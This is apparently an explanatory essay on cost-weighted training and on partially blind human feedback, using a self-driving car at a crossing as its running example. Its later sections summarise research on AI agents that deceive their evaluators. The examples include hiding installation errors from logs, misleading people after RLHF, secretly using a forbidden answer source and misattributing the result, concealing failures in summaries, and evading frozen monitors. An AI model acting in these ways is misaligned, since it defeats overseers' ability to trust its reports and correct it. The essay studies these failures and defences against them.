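| Reading | Posterior | Output with pedestrian cases weighted 99 to 1 | Decision at a 50% cut-off |
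|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.13% | 11% | Drive on |
| Medium | 2.9% | 75% | Brake |
| High | 32% | 98% | Brake |

A team that uses two of these methods at once corrects twice for the unequal losses. With weights of 99 to 1 and a cut-off of 1%, the car brakes whenever the posterior exceeds about 0.01%. It then brakes on every reading, which more than triples the expected loss.

Balancing the data also sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error, even if nobody intends it. At the crossing, using equal numbers of both cases and a 50% cut-off is equivalent to a weight of 49, which happens to give the right policy. On a road where pedestrians are present on 0.2% of approaches, the same procedure is equivalent to a weight of 499.

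The equivalence holds for a network that reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) point out that weighting never changes which of two cases has the higher output. They conclude that, for classifiers that grow more complex as the data grow, weighted and unweighted training end up performing identically on every measure once the cut-off is shifted. With limited data, the methods differ. Keeping one in 99 of the 9,800 empty approaches leaves only 99 of them, while copying examples makes training longer without adding information.

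Weighting training cases by cost remains common. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each case a weight that rises with the cost of the failure it records, and duplicates costly cases when the software doesn't accept weights. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that if people judge a classifier by costs, training it on the same costs should improve its performance.

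### X-rays, cats and maple trees

The economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, call this reasoning the "aligned learning premise", and found that it failed in both applications they tried. They trained one set of networks with weighted losses and another with ordinary log loss. They then applied the weights to the second set's outputs using the many-class version of the formula above, which multiplies each class's probability by its weight and divides by the sum of these products. Finally, they scored both sets on new images with the weighted loss, which only the first set had been trained to minimise.

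The first application was diagnosing chest X-rays. Autor and colleagues used 91,324 images from a public collection, each with a single label that named a disease or recorded no finding. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The network was a DenseNet, an image-recognition network with 121 layers, pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Each run made 40 passes through the training images. In each of four experiments, they gave a different disease 99 times the weight of any other class. In a fifth, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

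For the second application they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The network was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, also pretrained on other images. They again used a 99 to 1 weighting, this time favouring the class the network found hardest (cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100), because it already recognised the other classes almost perfectly. They ran every experiment five times with each method and kept the best test result from each run.

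| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss after weighted training | Weighted loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
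| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Weighting after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every experiment. In all but the infiltration experiment, its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, it did better after every pass through the data.

The differences shrink when the score depends only on the final diagnosis, not its probability. On this measure, which gives 99 times as much credit for recognising a case of the weighted class, weighting afterwards improved the pneumonia result by 5.8%, from 0.292 to 0.309. For cardiomegaly and infiltration the averages were equal to three decimal places, and for cats the gain was 0.1%. Models with different losses often make the same decisions, because an output can change a lot without crossing the cut-off. The smaller differences are the relevant ones for a car, since what matters is whether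 it brakes.

The car's problem also has only two classes, and in such problems the effect seems small even in the loss. In an earlier study, *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) trained networks to detect pneumonia alone, with weights of about 2, 9 and 99 to 1. The outputs closely followed the formula wp/(wp + 1 − p). When scored with the 99-to-1 weights, the networks trained with the lightest weights still had the lowest loss, but it was only about 0.4% lower than that of the networks trained with a weight of 99.

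An engineer who drops the weights still needs to adjust the network's outputs. In the pneumonia experiment, the networks trained without weights did clearly worse than the weighted ones when Autor and colleagues left the outputs unadjusted.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by splitting the network's task into learning which cases differ and choosing an output given what it has learned. Autor's lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2* (2026) describe this split with the ROC curve, which shows the share of true cases a classifier catches at each false-alarm rate. At the crossing, a car can stop for 70% of pedestrians and 3% of empty roads, or for 95% of pedestrians and 20% of empty roads. Choosing means picking a point on this curve, and learning means getting a better curve. The loss function's weights correctly reward picking the right point, but the same function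 also drives the learning.

In the extreme case where only the pedestrian cases carried any weight, the network would do best by always outputting 100%, and would gain nothing by examining the image. With a weight of 99 the effect is milder, but the outputs for many different posteriors are all close to 100%, so telling those posteriors apart lowers the loss very little. Autor and colleagues add that scaling up all the weights would not help, because engineers would have to lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) to match.

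We can use the crossing to measure this. The table shows how much a network's total loss over 10,000 approaches falls when it learns to separate two of the three readings that it had confused. The weights are scaled as in the experiments of Autor and colleagues, so that a network that always outputs the prior has the same loss with and without the weights.

| Readings the network learns to separate | Fall in loss without weights | Fall in loss with weights of 99 to 1 |
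|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 61 | 44 |
| Medium and high | 143 | 17 |

Both incentives fall, but the incentive to distinguish medium from high readings falls much further. The braking rule doesn't need that distinction, because the car brakes on both. It does need to distinguish low from medium readings, and the reward for doing so mostly remains. If the two weights added up to 2, as two weights of 1 do, that reward would rise to 69. On this account, weights can damage learning without necessarily damaging the decision. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and low readings at the crossing are in that range.

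According to Caplin and colleagues, networks respond to incentives to learn because training stops short of the minimum loss, at a point that depends partly on the loss function. For example, some training programs run fewer passes or take smaller steps once the loss stops falling. In the team's pneumonia tests, the networks behaved as if they were weighing a cost of learning against the loss, although this "pseudo-cost" need not correspond to any real expense.

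Statistical noise could produce the same results. About 0.3% of the X-rays used for training, roughly 200 images, showed pneumonia, and at a weighting of 99 to 1 they carried about a quarter of the total weight. A network can lower its loss by memorising quirks of so few images without getting better at diagnosing new patients. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument from classical statistics, that unweighted estimates are more precise when the noise is even. They object that, if this were the explanation, unweighted training would also have won without any adjustment, which did not happen. This objection seems weak, because unadjusted outputs estimate a different quantity and would lose on the weighted loss however precise they were. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, but both favour weighting after training.

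The two applications show that the premise does not always hold, but they don't establish that weighting in training usually does harm. Both involve classifying still images, with test images from the same collections as the training images, and nearly all the tests used one steep ratio. Autor and colleagues say their analysis leaves out sequential decisions and distribution shift, both of which a car faces.

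### When weighting in training can still help

The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, turned the argument of Autor and colleagues into a theorem for a state with two possible values. The theorem compares networks by how widely their posteriors spread around the prior, since a wider spread means more information. Training without costs in the loss is at least as good for every decision that depends on the state if including them makes extra information less valuable to the learner and one of the two trained networks is at least as informative as the other. A designer who leaves the costs out can also revise the cost of a needless stop later without retraining.

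The theorem depends mainly on its first condition. Gans shows that weighted log loss meets this condition only if neither weight exceeds 1. Larger weights can in principle make the network learn more. In the table above, the weight on pedestrian cases is about 1.25, so the theorem does not determine the outcome in the crossing example.

Sakho and colleagues found cases in which weights do improve learning. They studied decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions. When the probability of a positive case rose steadily with a single input, shallow trees had the same trade-off between precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases caught) with or without weights. They then added a narrow peak, a small range of inputs in which positive cases were common. Trees limited to four questions in a row mostly missed the peak without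 weights, but detected it in nearly every version when weights balanced the two classes. In four real data sets, weights made almost no difference to large forests of full-depth trees. When the trees were limited to two questions in a row, weights helped on credit-card data in which 0.2% of cases were positive. Weights may similarly help a small network in a car if its capacity is too limited to learn a rare pattern, such as feet visible under a parked van, alongside more common ones.

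Training time can limit what a network learns as much as its capacity can. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With the ordinary loss, it separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare from each other only at about step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. A simplified mathematical model reproduced this order, but in it the weights made no difference once training had finished. A network large enough to fit every training label drives each term of the loss towards zero, whatever its weight.

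These results are hard to reconcile with the X-ray experiments, in which the best networks appeared within the first ten passes and weighting still did worse. The tasks differ in several ways, including that the X-ray network had been trained beforehand and may already have had most of the features it needed. A team that has to stop early or fit its model onto a small chip would do well to train with and without weighting and compare the two models after adjusting the cut-off. Otherwise, the team may conclude that weighting improved learning when it only moved the cut-off.

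Another reason Gans gives for building costs into training is that people may not apply the cut-off properly. In one study he cites, radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. A cruder output that already reflects the costs takes less effort to use. But a designer can keep the unweighted training and simplify only what the user sees, for instance by showing three levels of risk, as Gans also suggests. The problem does not arise in a car, where a line of code compares the probability with 1%.

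Gans extends the comparison to language models. Developers can tune a model towards answers that human raters prefer, or leave it unchanged, sample several answers and use a separate scorer to pick one. He proves that tuning helps if the reward is correct and the aim stays fixed. If the relative importance of goals such as helpfulness and caution may change later, picking from samples works better than sufficiently strong tuning. The proof assumes that the scorer always finds the best answer the model could give, but a real scorer chooses from a handful of samples.

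### Adjusting afterwards requires the agent's probabilities

To adjust a cut-off, the designer needs a number to compare with it, such as a network's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is present. A network that turns camera images directly into braking and steering may not output one. If a supplier delivers the car's software as a sealed unit that returns only "brake" or "drive on", the buyer can't adjust the cut-off, so training has to account for how bad each kind of mistake is.

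Class weights do little harm if the designer knows them and can see the model's outputs. Autor and colleagues show that dividing each class's output by its weight and rescaling recovers the original probabilities. At the crossing, an output of 75% becomes (0.75/99) / (0.75/99 + 0.25), or 2.9%. The designer can't do the same with a bare decision to brake. From that, the designer can infer only that the reading was medium or high, which puts the probability of a pedestrian at 8.8%. If the designer later lowered the penalty for failing to stop from 99 to 20, the cut-off would rise to 4.8%, and the car should then brake on high readings only. The designer could make this change by adjusting one number if the probabilities were available, but couldn't tell from the decisions alone which of the 2,150 stops to drop.

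The probabilities also have to be accurate near the cut-off, which is difficult when the cut-off is 1%. If a network outputs 0.9% after a medium reading when the true probability is 2.9%, it scores almost perfectly on most measures, but its car drives on in front of 50 more pedestrians per 10,000 approaches. To find the error, engineers have to count the medium readings that came with a pedestrian. If 0.9% were accurate, 1,716 medium readings would include about 15 pedestrians, but the actual count would be near 50.

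Such a count depends on the labels being correct. The X-ray collection used synthetic labels, so a network trained on it learned how often an image carries the label "pneumonia", which differs slightly from how often the patient has the disease. If the people who label the crossing recordings miss some pedestrians, the network learns to predict what they marked, and a calibration check against the same labels will not reveal the error.

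## When the evaluator sees less than the agent

Evaluators who miss pedestrians in driving footage do more harm when the car learns from their scores of its own driving. They can score only what they observe, so two drives that look the same in the footage get the same score, even if the street was empty in one and a pedestrian had to jump back in the other. Training raises the expected score, so it favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

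### One failure in five

Suppose evaluators recognise only one in five failures to stop for a pedestrian, whatever the sensor reading was. They judge every stop correctly, because a person crossing in front of a stationary car is easy to see. The average penalty for failing to stop falls from 99 to 19.8, while the penalty for a needless stop remains 1. Braking now gives the lower average penalty only when 19.8p > 1 − p, which raises the threshold from 1% to 1/20.8, or about 4.8%. A medium reading means a 2.9% chance of a pedestrian, so the car no longer brakes.

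| Policy | Average penalty from evaluators | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0.396 | 1.98 |
| Brake on high only | 0.148 | 0.623 |
| Brake on medium and high | 0.216 | 0.295 |
| Always brake | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The policy that evaluators rank first costs more than twice as much as the one they rank second. More feedback from the same people would not help, because their average penalty would stay at 19.8.

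A designer who knows the detection rate can scale up the penalty for each recognised failure, here to 495, as with the footage that missed half of the pedestrians. But this works only if the rate is the same after every reading, and a pedestrian whom the sensors barely pick up is probably hard to see on film too. Suppose evaluators recognise 26% of failures after a high reading and 5% after a medium or low one. If the car never brakes, they still recognise about one in five failures overall. After a medium reading, however, the corrected penalty averages only 24.75 per failure, so the threshold is 3.9% and the car drives on as before.

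### What the evaluator believes about the rest

The formal analysis of partly blind human feedback began with Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an agent's attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains against that model. In their analysis the agent sees the full sequence of states s, while the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator fills the gap with a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that might lie behind the observation. If G(s) is the true return, meaning the total reward of the sequence, the evaluator rates the observation at

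Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s).

The larger the difference in ratings between two attempts, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer the better-rated one. Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so it treats these ratings as the true returns. When each sequence always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average rating, J_obs, instead of the highest average return, J, which the designer wanted.

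The two averages would agree if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. It could then score the policy correctly without watching anything, by working out its average performance. Real evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

A sequence has an *overestimation error* if its rating is above its true return, and an *underestimation error* if it is below. Writing E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors under a policy gives

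J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues then define two faults, each relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, which means it informs the evaluator better but does the task worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

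Their main theorem states that if RLHF selects a policy worse than the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. This follows from the equation above. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which means that its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

At the crossing, switching from the best policy to braking only on high readings raises E⁺ from 0.079 to 0.475 and improves the rating, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The definition is based only on errors and ratings, so it doesn't require the car to intend anything.

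### The log file

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and may now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no error in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

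A log that mentions only the drivers can mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The log then gets a rating of 1 − h(5 + r), while a visible failure gets −4. Hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6 (about 83%), so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure still rewards the agent for hiding it. With r = 20, the threshold falls to 20%. The table uses r = 1 and a 50% chance that the installation succeeds.

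| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Rating if h = 50% | Rating if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Suspicion solves the problem here, but not when the installation will probably fail. If the chance of success is 10%, the best choice is to stop, which returns 1, while an open attempt returns −2.5. Training selects a hidden attempt if h is 50% and an open attempt if h is 90%. The open attempt is overjustification, because the agent accepts a lower return to show that it isn't hiding an attempt. No value of h makes training select stopping, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better log if it succeeds.

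In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns a reward of 5 and failure a penalty of 1. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Verbose logging shows the evaluator that the installation succeeded, but it annoys the evaluator, which subtracts 1 from the reward. If installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should attempt it with normal logging. But if the evaluator puts the chance that a silent log means success above 30%, training selects an agent that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, training selects an agent that uses verbose logging. When Lang and colleagues ran RLHF with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and matched the theory with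 four exceptions in the NumPy example.

### When feedback still reveals the true return

A designer who knows what evaluators believe can try to infer the true return function from their ratings. But if two return functions produce the same rating for every possible log, the designer can't tell them apart, however much feedback there is. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible remaining errors the *ambiguity*, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. It contains the changes to the return function that leave every rating unchanged (ker **B**) and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce (im **Γ**). If the zero change is the only one in this set, feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

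The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Comparing an agent that fails immediately with one that stops immediately shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. Adding 1 to the rating for "Python installed, NumPy failed" therefore gives the value of stopping after Python. Suppose an evaluator who assigns a 50% probability to success rates the silent log 2.5 above that value. A success must then be worth 5.

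The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the true return is 11 either way. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the feedback is equally consistent with returns of 111 for success with suppression and −89 for success without it, which also average 11. An agent trained on those returns would suppress errors, even though the designer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

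Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy. It found the best policy in three. One of those successes was luck, because their theory predicted an ambiguity there. They also prove that small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. When there is, the correction can give worse results than ignoring the problem.

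### Evidence from language models

An evaluator who can see all the information may still not have time to take it in. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage misleading answers.

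Agents that use tools take steps that the evaluator never looks at. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a source of correct answers that they were forbidden to use. The models used it in less than 1% of cases before training, and in more than 99% after training on final answers alone. The trained models almost never succeeded without it, and in 5% to 15% of cases they also presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search.

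Li and colleagues write that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures for a role-playing task do not support this. The agent in that task had a mistake or an improper aim to hide from a user. Deception was common from the start. It rose in one model and fell in the other two, including from 69% to 31% in the largest model. The search result is clearer because using the forbidden source reliably raised the reward, while lying to the user may or may not have.

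Concealment also occurs in widely used models. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 of them on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and describes agents that hid a failure from the user and did something else without reporting it. According to Digital Applied's (2026) report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a lot, but a user who reads only the summaries still can't tell which ones are dishonest.

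### Showing the evaluator more

The most direct remedy is to let the evaluator see what the agent did. Li and colleagues added a second model, a monitor, which reads the full record of the agent's steps and may accuse it of deception. The monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation. If the verifier confirms it, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses some. The monitor and agent train together. This reduced use of the forbidden source to 0.0% for all three agent models, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, more than before any training. Role-play deception fell to between 6% and 9%. A 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised an 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a larger monitor did. Monitors that did not keep learning were much less reliable, because agents found ways around them.

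The arrangement depends on the verifier. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only equilibrium if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception and the verifier's errors stay below half the monitor's reward for a correct accusation. When they removed a simple check that the quoted text appears in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

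A monitor of this kind helps when the evidence has been recorded but nobody has time to read it. It can't quote evidence of a pedestrian whom no sensor recorded, and it would need to interpret the laser measurements for the drone's operator, who can't understand them. Even with more evidence, the evaluator will still make some errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn to predict these errors, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

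Full review is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few complete evaluations with many partial ones. At the crossing, engineers could examine a random tenth of the approaches with every available sensor. If they recognised every pedestrian, the penalties in that sample would be right on average. But a tenth of 10,000 approaches includes only about 20 pedestrians, very few to train on. The sample may be more useful for measuring how many failures the ordinary evaluators miss after each kind of reading.

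### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If designers can't show evaluators more, they can try to correct for what the evaluators miss, as the penalty of 495 did. Lang and colleagues needed a probability for every possible sequence of states. People don't form such probabilities, and a designer couldn't write them all down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these sequences with features, the few properties of an episode that people care about. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have.

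In an early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it. If the designer knows the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, the reward shows that they value grasping, and training can credit grasping instead of hovering. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a 20% chance that the car just missed someone, and rates the drive at −19.8 for that reason, reveals a value of −99 for failing to stop. If the footage never makes the evaluator suspect a failure, the ratings contain no information about how bad the evaluator considers one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur.

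Lang and Forré show that the designer can use a richer model in place of the evaluator's exact list of features if the model's features translate linearly into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs, and if the model leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. The second condition is harder to meet with a richer model, because the feedback must determine a value for each extra feature.

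Training can also target the listener's beliefs directly. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each statement, a language model estimated what the buyer now believed about each feature of the house. They call the distance between those beliefs and the truth *belief misalignment*, and it matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried. It also detects omissions and misleading statements that are literally true. Training models to keep this distance small reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

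However, calculating the distance requires knowing the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues knew it because they had written the description of the house. Li and colleagues object that this requirement limits such methods to tasks with known facts or measurable beliefs. The method suits simulations, where the designer sets the state, better than feedback on real drives, where the original problem is that the evaluator doesn't know the state.

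### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the evaluator gets the missing information later. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for an 8K television, for example, finds out at home whether the one they bought is 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A separate language model played the customers during training. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots.

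| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate as long as their errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many stages.

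Real outcomes can replace simulated ones when the agent is making forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained language models to predict real events, rewarded them after each event resolved, and reported substantially better calibration and accuracy than strong pretrained models. The method relies on outcomes that are independent of the model.

Many of an agent's actions affect which outcomes anyone sees. In the study by Liang and colleagues, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked people out of good purchases would have drawn few complaints. At the crossing, a collision leaves a record, but if the car fails to stop and the pedestrian jumps back, the footage may look like an empty road. Waiting longer doesn't help with such near misses. Engineers can stage them on a test track with a dummy whose position they know, which lets them score every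 approach correctly. The car doesn't get such accurate feedback on the street, where it has to act on what it learned from the dummy.

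## Why good behaviour in training does not settle behaviour on new signals

Suppose a car approaches a dummy on a test track 10,000 times without making a mistake. At least two rules would produce this record. The car may brake when someone is in the road, or it may brake when a reviewer watching the camera footage would say someone is in the road. Both rules produce the same behaviour as long as the dummy stands in plain view.

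| Situation | Brake if someone is in the road | Brake if a reviewer would see someone |
|---|---|---|
| Track, dummy in plain view | Brake | Brake |
| Track, no dummy | Drive on | Drive on |
| Street, person behind a van whom only the laser detects | Brake | Drive on |
| Street, life-size advertisement that looks like a person on film | Drive on | Brake |

Moving from the track to the street is a distribution shift, and the car's perfect record on the track doesn't help predict what it will do on the street. Both rules gave every label on the track a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule, each recording left the odds between them unchanged. If the team's training procedure produces the reviewer rule in one run out of ten, the probability that this car follows it is still 10% after 10,000 perfect approaches. A single approach with the dummy hidden behind a van would show which rule the car follows,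 but only if an engineer thinks of staging it.

### The learning algorithm breaks the tie

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learning algorithm determines which one the agent learns. Its tendency to favour some rules over others is its *inductive bias*, which acts as a prior over rules. The designer can influence this bias, and so the car's behaviour on the street, by choosing the network's architecture, the starting model, the order of the data and when to stop training. But nobody can yet calculate which choice leads to which rule.

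The usual hope is that the intended rule is also the simplest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps, fit simpler functions earlier in training. Strong language models trained on labels from weaker ones corrected some of the errors in those labels. They did so more reliably after extra training on unlabelled material related to the task, which suggests that the right concept was easier to find when it was already prominent in the network.

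However, the strong models also copied some of the errors. Harris and colleagues point out that a systematic error can be simple too. If raters like agreement, "agree with the user" is a short rule that lowers the loss a lot. It is also unclear which rule is simpler in the car's case. The reviewer rule sounds more complicated because it refers to a reviewer's judgement as well as the road. But for a network trained on millions of images with human labels, "looks like a person on film" may be easier to compute than "is a person".

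### The diamond in the vault

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the underlying problem inaccessible information. For example, developers can check a model's predictions of what a person, Alice, will say next. To predict well, the model may need to represent what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its reports of her thoughts. Christiano counted such information as accessible only if a model trained on checkable questions also answers the uncheckable ones correctly. Rewarding the model for plausible reports could instead teach it to say what people find convincing.

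Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes an AI system guarding a diamond in an imaginary vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because someone has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

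The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. Both get every training question right. When a plan is too sophisticated for people to follow, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is missing.

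Christiano and colleagues then looked for training data that would rule out the human simulator. For each proposal, they looked for a way it could still fail.

| Proposed source of labels | How training could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and labels the result | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who checks every trick that people could think of |
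| AI assistants speed up science, and people label with their improved understanding | The reporter simulates people with the best understanding that science could reach on the available computing budget |
| People adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video | The new model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people cannot write the labels |

For example, suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give an answer that contradicts the operator's label, so the error would be detected. But a reporter that goes through all 100 weaknesses would match the label, even though it would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

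They concluded that better data is not enough and that developers also need an inductive bias towards the direct translator, for instance through an extra term in the loss. They rejected a proposal as soon as anyone could describe a plausible case in which it fails, so their work does not show how often the human simulator would appear in practice. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard. The theorems that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 contribute to that understanding.

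### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to state the problem. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, the training reward and facts about the world, and the arrows show what influences what. An arrow into a decision means the agent sees the variable at the arrow's start before it decides. A distribution shift changes how some variables are generated. An agent is *robustly capable* under a set of conditions if its policy is optimal in every one of them.

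In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent reads programs and says whether each is correct. A human engineer also judges each program, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. All the training programs are simple enough for the engineer to judge without error, so saying whether the program is correct and saying what the engineer would conclude are both optimal policies. The two policies give different answers on adversarial code, which has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that says what the engineer would conclude an *evaluation simulator*, a more general name for the human simulator.

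An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes give an honest answer that is false. A referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes also gives an honest answer that is false.

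Under Theorem 4.1, a sufficiently capable agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones if its observations give the true answer a probability of 1. This condition is strict, and no reading at the crossing meets it. Even after a high reading, the probability that someone is in the road is only 32%, so the honest answer to "Is someone in the road?" is no, yet the car should brake. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition of honesty because language models mostly make plain statements.

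Their central result uses two further definitions. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under all training conditions. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent is optimal for the training objective during training, but under new conditions competently pursues a different objective and does very poorly on the training objective. For example, a car that skilfully avoids whatever reviewers would notice has misgeneralised its goal, while a car that brakes at random in snow has only lost its competence.

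**Lemma 1.** Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable under the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another that differs substantially from it elsewhere, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises.

The proof constructs such an agent, which pursues the other objective optimally under every condition. Under the training conditions, its policies are also optimal for the training objective, so the strategy may output this agent. Under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for the agent's objective performs very poorly on the designer's objective.

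**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

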